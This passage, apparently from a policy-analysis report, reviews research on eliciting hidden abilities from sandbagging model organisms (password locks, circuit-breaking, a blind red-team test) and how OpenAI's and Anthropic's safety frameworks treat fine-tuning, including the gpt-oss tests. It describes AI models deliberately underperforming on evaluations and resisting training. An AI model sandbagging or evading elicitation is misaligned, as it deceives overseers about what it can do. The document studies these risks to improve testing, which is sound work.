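In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding "circuit-breaking", a second round of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from models with and without circuit-breaking, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the necessary access, and their results suggest that combining methods helps.

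Two papers from 2026 cast some doubt on that recommendation. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) fine-tuned eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had plain password locks. The average recovery for each model was between 90% and 103% of the gap. But on a circuit-broken model they built, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of its ceiling when given the password.

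In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in Mistral models of the two kinds from *The Elicitation Game*. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly, not shares of the gap. Those in the last three columns are averages of five runs.

| Lock and model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Start of the answer supplied | Full fine-tuning | LoRA (a lighter form of fine-tuning) | The paper's own training method |
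|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, base model | 57.8 | 57.0 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Plain, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 50.3 | 17.8 | 21.5 | 51.6 |
| Circuit-broken, base model | 26.8 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 39.2 |

Full fine-tuning did far worse on the plain locks than putting five examples in the prompt. Its results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across the five runs on the first model. The paper's own method, which trains a small number of parameters in selected parts of the network, did much better on these locks with the same number of demonstrations. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how the researchers trained the model, not from a lack of data. They were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best out of ordinary fine-tuning. Under a rule that required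 only fine-tuning, the 17.8% result would count as compliance.

The scoring method can also exaggerate how much of an ability researchers have recovered. Le and colleagues applied a form of steering to the circuit-broken model that *The Elicitation Game* had released. Steering appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only which answer letter the model favoured, but 35% when they let the model write freely and required coherent text.

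### A blind test of a testing team

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, removed that advantage by using two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. The other team, of three or four people, had to work out which models were hiding an ability and on which tests they hid it.

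The testers first had 160 person-hours in which they were not allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, which was hiding its ability on many tasks, was fit to deploy. Prompting misled them because it raised the scores of some honest models more than it raised Cedar's.

They then had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune on up to sixteen demonstrations. One demonstration was enough to expose Cedar, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train the other sandbagging model, Oak, on hacking challenges, the only kind of test where it underperformed. When the researchers did this afterwards, already knowing that Oak was sandbagging, one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so most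 of the gain from fine-tuning probably did not come from hidden ability.

Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on a hard science test after training on a single demonstration, so the testers kept believing, wrongly, that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for a safety threshold, because the developer needs to know what the model can do but often doesn't need to know why it first scored lower.

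Two easier kinds of training did not recover the hidden abilities. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests brought refusals close to zero but recovered no hidden ability from either sandbagging model. Earlier studies had more success with such training, often using data closer to the test. Still, a tester who has a helpful-only model can't assume that tests will reveal everything the model can do.

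### Bounding the attacker and bounding the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two limits that a developer may want to establish through elicitation. The first is a limit on what a human attacker could get out of the model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it. The second is a limit on what the model itself might do in use, if something about real deployment brings out behaviour that the test did not.

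The first limit is that testers need to be at least as skilled and well resourced as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. That is plausible, but most testing teams are much smaller, and Petrov and Volkov's competitions showed how much outsiders can achieve on a small budget. Testers also have to keep matching attackers as methods improve. A developer that keeps its model on secure servers can repeat the test and respond to the results. Once it has published the weights, however, it can't take them back, and no team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on them.

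The second limit needs different assumptions. A developer that only prompts a helpful-only model has to argue either that the training that removed refusals also removed other kinds of underperformance, or that any remaining kinds are unlikely. The refusal training in Taylor and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the first claim. Redwood Research defended the second by arguing that models at the time could barely reason their way to targeted sandbagging, but that defence weakens with each generation of models. *Exploration Hacking* still finds no natural tendency in current frontier models to resist training in this way, but it does find that they can already reason strategically about it.

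If the developer fine-tunes instead, the argument has three steps, and the experiments show that each can fail:

- The model has to underperform on the training tasks too, or training has nothing to correct. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, so training it on other tasks was useless.
- Good performance has to earn a better training score than underperformance. Demonstrations from a weaker model fail here, because they reward the model for copying weak answers.
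- Training has to actually remove the underperformance. On Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model it mostly didn't.

This distinction changes what a developer can claim in the invented case of the 100 cyber tasks, where the model solved 38 with tools and 56 after fine-tuning. If the developer lets nobody else train the model, it can still defend 38 as an estimate of what an attacker could get from the model, but not as a limit on what the model can do by itself. Fine-tuning helps test the second claim even if no attacker will ever be able to fine-tune the model.

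### What a standard could require

The evidence supports requiring fine-tuning from any developer that treats a low score as an upper limit on the model's own ability. The training set can be small, since tens or hundreds of demonstrations are enough in most of these experiments. The requirement would need to specify that the demonstrations be correct and of the same kind as the test tasks. Testers should also train several times, because single runs vary so much, and try prompting, because it sometimes does better. The final result would be the highest score that holds up on separate test tasks.

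Such a rule would sometimes overstate what a model was hiding, as it did with Oak, and a developer might add safeguards it didn't need. Publishing the scores before and after training would at least show the difference. The rule would also need exceptions. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers, but warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model works, and that for open-ended research nobody may be able to produce a good example answer.

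A standard could also use planted abilities to examine the testers. METR proposed a password-locked model as an optional check on its own procedure. An examining body could instead give a team a mix of locked models and models that hide nothing, then record how much of each locked model's hidden performance the team recovers. The worst result is more informative than the average, because a team that recovers 100% on four models and 20% on a fifth still averages 84% despite missing most of the hidden performance in one model.

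Making enough test models is not a great obstacle. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 sandbagging models, made from three small open models with four kinds of lock. Finding the time to test them is harder. Taylor and colleagues' testers spent 240 hours on five models, and at that rate 48 would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Testing fewer models would give only weak assurance. If a team unlocks ten models out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 48 out of 48, the limit drops to about 6%, but this assumes that the models are independent of each other, which variations on three base models are not. The examiners would also need to keep making new models, since a team could practise on published ones. Only the developer can plant an ability in a closed frontier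 model, so an outside examiner would have to use smaller open models or rely on the developer's help.

### Whether artificial locks resemble real ones

A planted lock may be very different from real underperformance, and it could mislead in either direction. Planted locks may be too easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues note that theirs can amount to a simple rule, and that they specifically trained the hidden skill, which may make it easier to recover. When they trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place, instead of adding it later, unlocking took two to four times as much data. They also consider their results more informative about deliberate hiding than about ordinary elicitation failures, which probably account for most of the elicitation gap today.

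Planted locks may also be too hard a test of elicitation. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without needing to reason about it, whereas a model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. Circuit-breaking also adds a deliberate defence against elicitation, which a model that underperforms by accident would lack.

Redwood Research expects fine-tuning to work much the same way whatever causes the underperformance. If so, the resemblance would matter less. It suggests checking this on a few very different locks. Later results don't fit that expectation well, because the same general method recovered nearly all of the hidden ability from Le and colleagues' plain locks but almost none from their circuit-broken one.

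The objection weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. A team that unlocks every planted model may still fail on a real one, which may be different. But if a team misses an ability that one demonstration would have revealed, it has a problem even if the lock was unrealistic. A standard could therefore reasonably require testers to pass such a test before doing this work, but a developer shouldn't use their pass to justify a smaller safety margin.

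## What OpenAI and Anthropic promised about fine-tuning

In December 2023, before Greenblatt and colleagues published their experiments, OpenAI promised to fine-tune its models for safety tests. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of dangerous ability: cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and acting autonomously. For each, the company would test its base models with carefully written prompts and would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". Mitigations are safeguards such as refusals. The aim was to test the "worst known case", a model tailored to the dangerous task.

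The promise applied whether or not anybody outside OpenAI could train the model. OpenAI would run its tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so tripling both the compute and the algorithms' efficiency multiplies it by nine. If a new model had 16 times the effective compute of the last one, that would be four doublings. With four kinds of ability to test, a literal reading of the promise would require about 16 fine-tuned versions, each with its own training data.

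If tests put a model at "high" risk before safeguards, OpenAI would have to tighten its security and hold the model back until safeguards brought the risk down to "medium". In one of the framework's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique, and forecasts that use it put cyber risk at "critical" within six months. The company then has to respond. So OpenAI accepted in writing that better elicitation alone can change a risk assessment.

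However, the framework did not require any particular amount of training data, computation or skilled labour. The worst *known* case depends on how much the team has tried, so a team that trained a model on ten examples could claim to have met the wording. OpenAI also promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the method. These audits might have made up for the gap, but OpenAI's own advisory group, leadership and board would decide how often they took place.

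### Whether OpenAI did the tests

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later tried to find out whether the company was keeping its word, but couldn't tell from its public reports. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), he calls OpenAI's vision "truly laudable and great" and writes that no other company had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models. He thinks all the leading companies should do this testing, because those that don't will underestimate the risks. For companies unwilling or unable to do it yet, he argues that many intermediate improvements are available.

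One commenter under the post objects that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, since people later build better scaffolds and train it for new tasks. Someone agrees in a reply, but points out that companies sometimes already have an internal version specialised for some domain and don't seem to test that either. Testing an existing version would cost much less than training a new one, so a rule could reasonably start there.

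Another commenter, Daniel, was on a team that helped start dangerous capability testing in 2022. He remembers warning that the work would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. His colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would become important, and settled for weaker methods in the meantime. "Worse than useless" seems too strong, because a model that succeeds at a dangerous task has shown the ability even if testers did little to elicit it. The warning applies better when a model fails, since failure after weak elicitation can reassure people more than it should.

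AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, openly distrusts OpenAI. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of ignoring the fine-tuning part of the 2023 text and the promise of outside audits. A lack of published results can't prove that no tests took place, so Adler's more cautious conclusion fits the public evidence better.

The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises the newspaper's report, adds the example of o3-mini, a small reasoning model. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. The GPT-4o result is weak evidence about o3-mini,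 because even if o3-mini beat the fine-tuned GPT-4o without any extra training, nobody would know how much fine-tuning could improve it.

Lack of time may be part of the explanation. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while people involved in testing o3 said they had only days. Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous task takes custom data and outside experts, and a team that starts looking for them once the model is ready probably won't finish within days. A company could avoid some of the delay by preparing the data in advance and reusing it for each new model.

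The Decoder also reports OpenAI's reply. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thinks the company has found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed out that there is no standardised requirement for processes like fine-tuning, and said it follows best practices and documents them openly.

The point about standards is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because OpenAI had written its own requirement in 2023 and didn't need an industry standard to meet it. The appeal to best practices is also hard to check because there is no agreed best practice for fine-tuning. A company could fine-tune on a thousand examples, on ten, or not at all, and describe its work in the same words.

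In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run the same tests on models with and without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), a position paper based on disclosures from leading companies, found that they rarely test both versions. It also found that their methods aren't standardised and that the results are often too vague to inform policy.

### OpenAI's narrower promise of April 2025

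OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that Adler complained OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the document. However, OpenAI still promises to test fine-tuned versions of models that attackers could fine-tune themselves.

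| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Versions trained for each kind of misuse | Only where attackers would have that access |
| Refusals | Test the model without safeguards, then with them | Test a version that almost never refuses |
| Outside check | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties take part if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it |
| What the result represents | The "worst known case" | A lower bound on what the model can do |

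OpenAI did fine-tune gpt-oss, whose weights it released that August, so it has applied the narrower rule at least once.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If nobody outside the company can train a model, testing a fine-tuned version overstates what an attacker could get from it. Fine-tuned versions are also expensive, and OpenAI might do more good by spending the money on longer runs or better scaffolds. In the invented case of the 100 cyber tasks, the 2023 promise would make the developer count the 56 tasks the model solved after fine-tuning, even if the developer kept the weights private.

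But in Redwood Research's terms, the 2023 tests would have helped limit what the model itself might do, while the 2025 tests cover only what an expected attacker could get it to do.

The narrower rule fits one of OpenAI's categories badly. In the "AI self-improvement" category, a model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The people who would use this ability work at OpenAI and can presumably train the model. If elicitation should match the access users will have, OpenAI ought to fine-tune for this category even if it keeps the weights private. OpenAI could reply that its rule concerns attackers and that this category has none, but then it would need another rule for deciding how hard to elicit.

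More generally, AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's new framework doesn't mention a safety buffer to allow for better elicitation, even though OpenAI accepts that its results are only lower bounds. The new framework also has less about forecasting than the old one did. The blog complains too that the framework contains nothing about elicitation, which is too harsh, since the framework commits OpenAI to remove refusals and use the best available scaffolds. But outsiders can't calculate from the published text how far below a threshold a model must score.

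In the new framework, OpenAI does commit to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each category and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary. That list doesn't specifically include the number of training examples, the length of runs or the methods testers tried and abandoned. A reader would need those details to judge whether a low score came from a weak model or from weak elicitation.

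### The numbers in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The tests determined when that commitment took effect, so a model could reach the next level without triggering the pause if testers elicited its capabilities only weakly.

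Beth Barnes of METR, who helped draft the elicitation terms, described three of them in a forum comment. A model passes a task if it succeeds in 10% of attempts. Testers spend about $1,000 of computation on each task. They build good scaffolding and fine-tune the model on a development set of tasks similar to the ones that define the threshold.

The first term can change a result substantially. Suppose a model solves each of ten tasks in one attempt out of five. Under the 10% rule, it passes all ten. If the tester averages the success rates instead, as METR does in its own protocol, the same model scores 20%. The 10% rule makes sense if a single success could do serious harm, or if a little more work would make an unreliable ability reliable.

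The $1,000 was also generous, at least at recent prices. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, it would buy 100 million tokens, as many as AISI used in its longest simulated attacks in 2026. In 2023, it would have bought far fewer tokens from a leading model. Because prices change so quickly, a standard that set a budget in dollars would need regular revision.

Of the promised terms, later experiments best support fine-tuning on similar tasks, since training Taylor and colleagues' model Oak on other kinds of tasks recovered no performance.

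Barnes thought there was perhaps a one in a thousand chance that better scaffolding and fine-tuning could overcome the key limitations of AI agents at the time. Even at those odds, she wrote, she wouldn't scale up or openly release existing systems if she personally ran the world. On that view, a test needs to do more than show that a dangerous ability is unlikely.

The three terms come from Barnes's description. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) confirms that the early policy had numerical requirements and gives two others, 1% of compute for elicitation and a "6x buffer" between current models and a threshold. If a training run cost $100 million, 1% would be $1 million, about half the upper limit that METR later suggested for a whole evaluation. That amount would also have paid for most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues examined.

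The buffer was less generous than it sounds, because Anthropic tested again after effective compute had grown fourfold. If the buffer is in the same unit, a model that only just satisfied it could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 to cover everything else, including better elicitation. By Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates, a single missed technique could have used up all of that.

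### How Anthropic replaced the numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic had not explicitly designed the evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The latest round of evaluations finished three days late, which gave the teams more time to improve their elicitation. The company considered the risk of serious under-elicitation low and began to track such gaps systematically.

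These admissions are an argument for specific rules. Anthropic could identify the missing buffer because its policy contained a number, and outsiders could then read about the failure. A similar admission is harder to imagine under a policy that requires only a reasonable effort.

The company drew nearly the opposite lesson, that it needed more flexibility. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, replaced the 1% and the sixfold buffer with two general requirements. Testers had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the model's results. Anthropic also extended the time between assessments from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

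Anthropic explained in the changelog that specific methods can go out of date when new research appears, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise buffer. Both reasons are true, but neither required Anthropic to remove the figures altogether. The policy already had version numbers and a changelog, so Anthropic could have revised the figures whenever they went out of date. Even a buffer known to be imprecise gives outsiders something to check and criticise.

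The new wording improved on the old in one respect, because matching an adversary's effort ties elicitation to a threat model, whereas 1% of compute is the same whether the adversary is a lone novice or a government laboratory. But Anthropic would have needed to say who the adversary is and what resources they have. A requirement to match five engineers with $500,000 and three months would be easy to audit, even if people disagreed with the figures.

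Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026 and which the changelog calls a comprehensive rewrite, drops the requirement to match adversaries. The body of the policy requires neither fine-tuning nor any particular level of elicitation. Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing the evaluations and results for each model covered. The company believes it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

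Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. This is close to a request for the standard that the field lacks. In the meantime, each developer decides how much elicitation its argument needs.

The policy does provide for outside review by people who understand how evaluations can mislead. A reviewer with a nearly complete Risk Report could object that the testers never fine-tuned the model. But version 3.0 requires such a review only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and leaves out important information. In a separate review about once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but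 the policy has no elicitation procedure for that reviewer to check.

In Anthropic's defence, elicitation matters less when a developer assumes that its model has a dangerous ability. The company plans to keep its current safeguards, or stronger ones, against its models helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. If it applies these safeguards whatever a model scores, it doesn't need a low score to justify releasing that model.

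That defence doesn't apply to thresholds that Anthropic believes its models have not reached. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Stronger elicitation would help here, but the usual kind of fine-tuning might not work, because Taylor and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to write good demonstrations for open-ended research. A policy could still require testers to try, or to explain why they didn't.

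Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now request an external review of a Risk Report. Since version 3.4, Anthropic also has to disclose each redaction in the public report. None of the changes in the changelog restores a requirement on elicitation.

### Elicitation in other companies' frameworks

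OpenAI and Anthropic have written about elicitation in some detail. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025 and finds a commitment to full elicitation in seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. This commitment was the least common of the nine elements METR looked for. All twelve policies addressed safeguards for released models, and eleven addressed protecting the weights.

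Magic and xAI set capability thresholds but make no matching commitment on elicitation. METR notes that both rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. This makes the omission more serious, because even a precise threshold does little to constrain a developer that can choose how hard to elicit its model's capabilities.

METR counted intentions, and its definition doesn't require any particular method or amount of effort, so a company that wrote one sentence about avoiding underestimates could be listed alongside one that fine-tuned every model. METR also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, two months before Anthropic rewrote it as version 3.0. It isn't clear that Anthropic would still qualify under the new version.

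SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, graded the same twelve companies' policies more strictly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%.

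That combined score was lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%, and highest for governance, at 75%. SaferAI suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing frontier AI risks are still being developed. This supports Anthropic's claim that the science is immature, but it doesn't explain why most companies make so little use of existing practices. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, less than half of the 39% that the best existing practices would earn.

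Outside and independent checks were also scarce. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would be well placed to confirm that a promised fine-tuning test had taken place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a commitment sensibly or backed away from it. Anthropic explained why it dropped its numbers in 2024, so readers can at least dispute its reasons.

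SaferAI graded companies' written policies, so a good grade doesn't show that a company followed them. OpenAI's 2023 promise would presumably have earned credit for fine-tuning even while Adler was struggling to find evidence of the tests. A company could also get a poor grade despite careful elicitation if it left that work out of its policy.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. Barnes worried that criticism of safety policies would teach companies to say and do as little as possible, and she wanted critics of one company to also name the prominent companies with no policy. OpenAI attracted criticism over fine-tuning because it had made the strongest promise. The law may now strengthen the incentive, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer worried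 about a fine would be safer writing something vague about elicitation than giving a number, unless the law or a shared standard required every developer to give one.

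## How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and outsiders reviewed it

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025, so its April promise to test fine-tuned versions applied. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes how the company ran these tests. It is the fullest public account of fine-tuning a model for a safety test.

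Developers of earlier open models had reported how often those models refused unsafe requests. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the refusals away, so a refusal rate describes only the version the developer released. OpenAI therefore asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach the "High" threshold in biology or hacking. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models significantly more dangerous in biology than they already were.

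### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect data on the dangerous task. They assume this attacker can spend seven figures in dollars on computation but lacks the expertise and computation to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

This is much more definite than Google DeepMind's "motivated bad actor", so critics can dispute it. The assumption about computation, for example, looks doubtful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. The figure leaves out failed experiments, data and staff, so expertise is probably a bigger barrier than money.

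The paper gives the attacker's budget but not what OpenAI spent. Another developer trying to match the exercise wouldn't know whether to spend $50,000 or $5 million.

The assumption also leaves out well-meaning companies. METR, which reviewed the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights and benefit from the start-up's expertise. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker.

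### The two kinds of training

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for answering them. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general benchmarks.

It then tried to make the model as capable as possible in each of the two subjects. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser, answer biology questions and solve laboratory problems. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges with a command line and a browser. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

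Outside reviewers need to know about these choices, because each could change the score. They would also want to know how much computation the training used. Wallace and colleagues shared only high-level details to avoid giving attackers instructions, but disclosing the total would help reviewers a good deal while helping attackers very little.

### Biology results

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own and four more with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. It compared the fine-tuned model with a no-refusals version of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High". It also compared the fine-tuned model with three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

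| OpenAI's biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on ("tacit") knowledge | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
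| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Significantly better |

Refusals made the most obvious difference on the long written questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts. Testing only the released model would have shown no ability. But on both tests of laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts, even with training data aimed at that weakness.

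On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues also tried having the model answer each question several times and counting its most common answer. This did not improve the score on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. But pooling answers can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If it chooses the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, pooling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether other methods could raise the score.

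### Hacking results

Training improved hacking ability much less. The score on professional hacking challenges rose slightly, but random variation could explain the increase. OpenAI reports that the score was still three points below o3's. Without hints, no model completed any of five exercises in simulated computer networks.

The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals couldn't improve its results. The browser didn't help much either, as the trained model didn't try to use it in 74% of runs and found something useful in only 4%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach. The model had already been trained extensively in these skills, so the researchers weren't surprised that more hacking practice made little difference.

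METR's 2024 guidelines suggest a less reassuring interpretation. They treat some failures of this kind as spurious, so a tester who followed the guidelines would have had to correct those failures before relying on the score.

OpenAI also trained the model to imitate successful runs by a stronger model, and let it choose the best of several possible actions at each step. No method raised the score by more than four points. Wei and colleagues reported a much larger improvement, but it isn't directly comparable because their baseline allowed only one attempt at each challenge, whereas OpenAI already counted a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded.

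Wallace and colleagues then estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They used this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how independent the attempts are. An α of 1 means they are fully independent, and a lower value means the model tends to fail in the same way each time. If p is 20%, for instance, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds is 93% when α is 1 and 54% when α is 0.5.

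They put the number at 367 attempts, which they call a naive estimate. Only an attacker who can retry unobserved could make that many. The estimate also means the score was still rising with more attempts. Wei and colleagues' proposed rule would have required OpenAI to continue until the score levelled off.

### Comparing gpt-oss with other models

OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below the "High" threshold largely by comparing it with o3. The fine-tuned model scored below o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The reasoning is sensible, but the margin may be small. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, and in July 2025, a month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology.

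Better elicitation could eliminate a small margin. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biological documents OpenAI had filtered out. In its model card, OpenAI says it designed the biology tests to find the upper bound of the model's ability, but calls the hacking scores probable lower bounds. The biology scores are surely lower bounds too.

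When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, it did not fine-tune those models, so it underestimated what attackers could do with them. If they nearly matched gpt-oss without extra training, they would probably have matched or beaten it with the same training. This supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little new danger. It doesn't show that the other models were safe, because OpenAI didn't test how far an attacker could improve them.

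This kind of comparison also gets easier to pass as other developers release better models. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out partway through the tests. The newer models made gpt-oss look less significant. If ten developers in turn each release a model three points better than the last, the best available score rises by 30 points without any one release looking important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

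OpenAI did not train the model specifically for AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework, but it did test the released model and the version without refusals on tasks in this category. Wallace and colleagues reason that further training was unlikely to help much because the model was far from the threshold and had already trained on many software and research tasks. The hacking results give this prediction some support, but it has not been tested.

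### What METR could review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its method. METR published its own account in October 2025. METR's recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and use data that OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI also had to be able to implement them within 14 business days.

That is just under three weeks, while METR's protocol allows a month for an evaluation. The limit probably ruled out anything that required recruiting many biologists, such as writing a large new set of training examples. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

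METR also gave its advice before OpenAI ran the final experiments. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, the closed o4-mini. They also questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI then fine-tuned gpt-oss in light of their comments. METR relied on the published paper and OpenAI's explanations to judge the changes, so it reviewed the method but did not independently confirm the results.

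METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text before publication. METR says these terms did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of how OpenAI decides whether a model is "High", because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in a way METR thought relevant, but not what the differences were.

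### The six urgent recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline before this exercise. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore easily determine whether it counted as "High". The test has only 108 questions, so random variation alone gives a score near 50% a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way.

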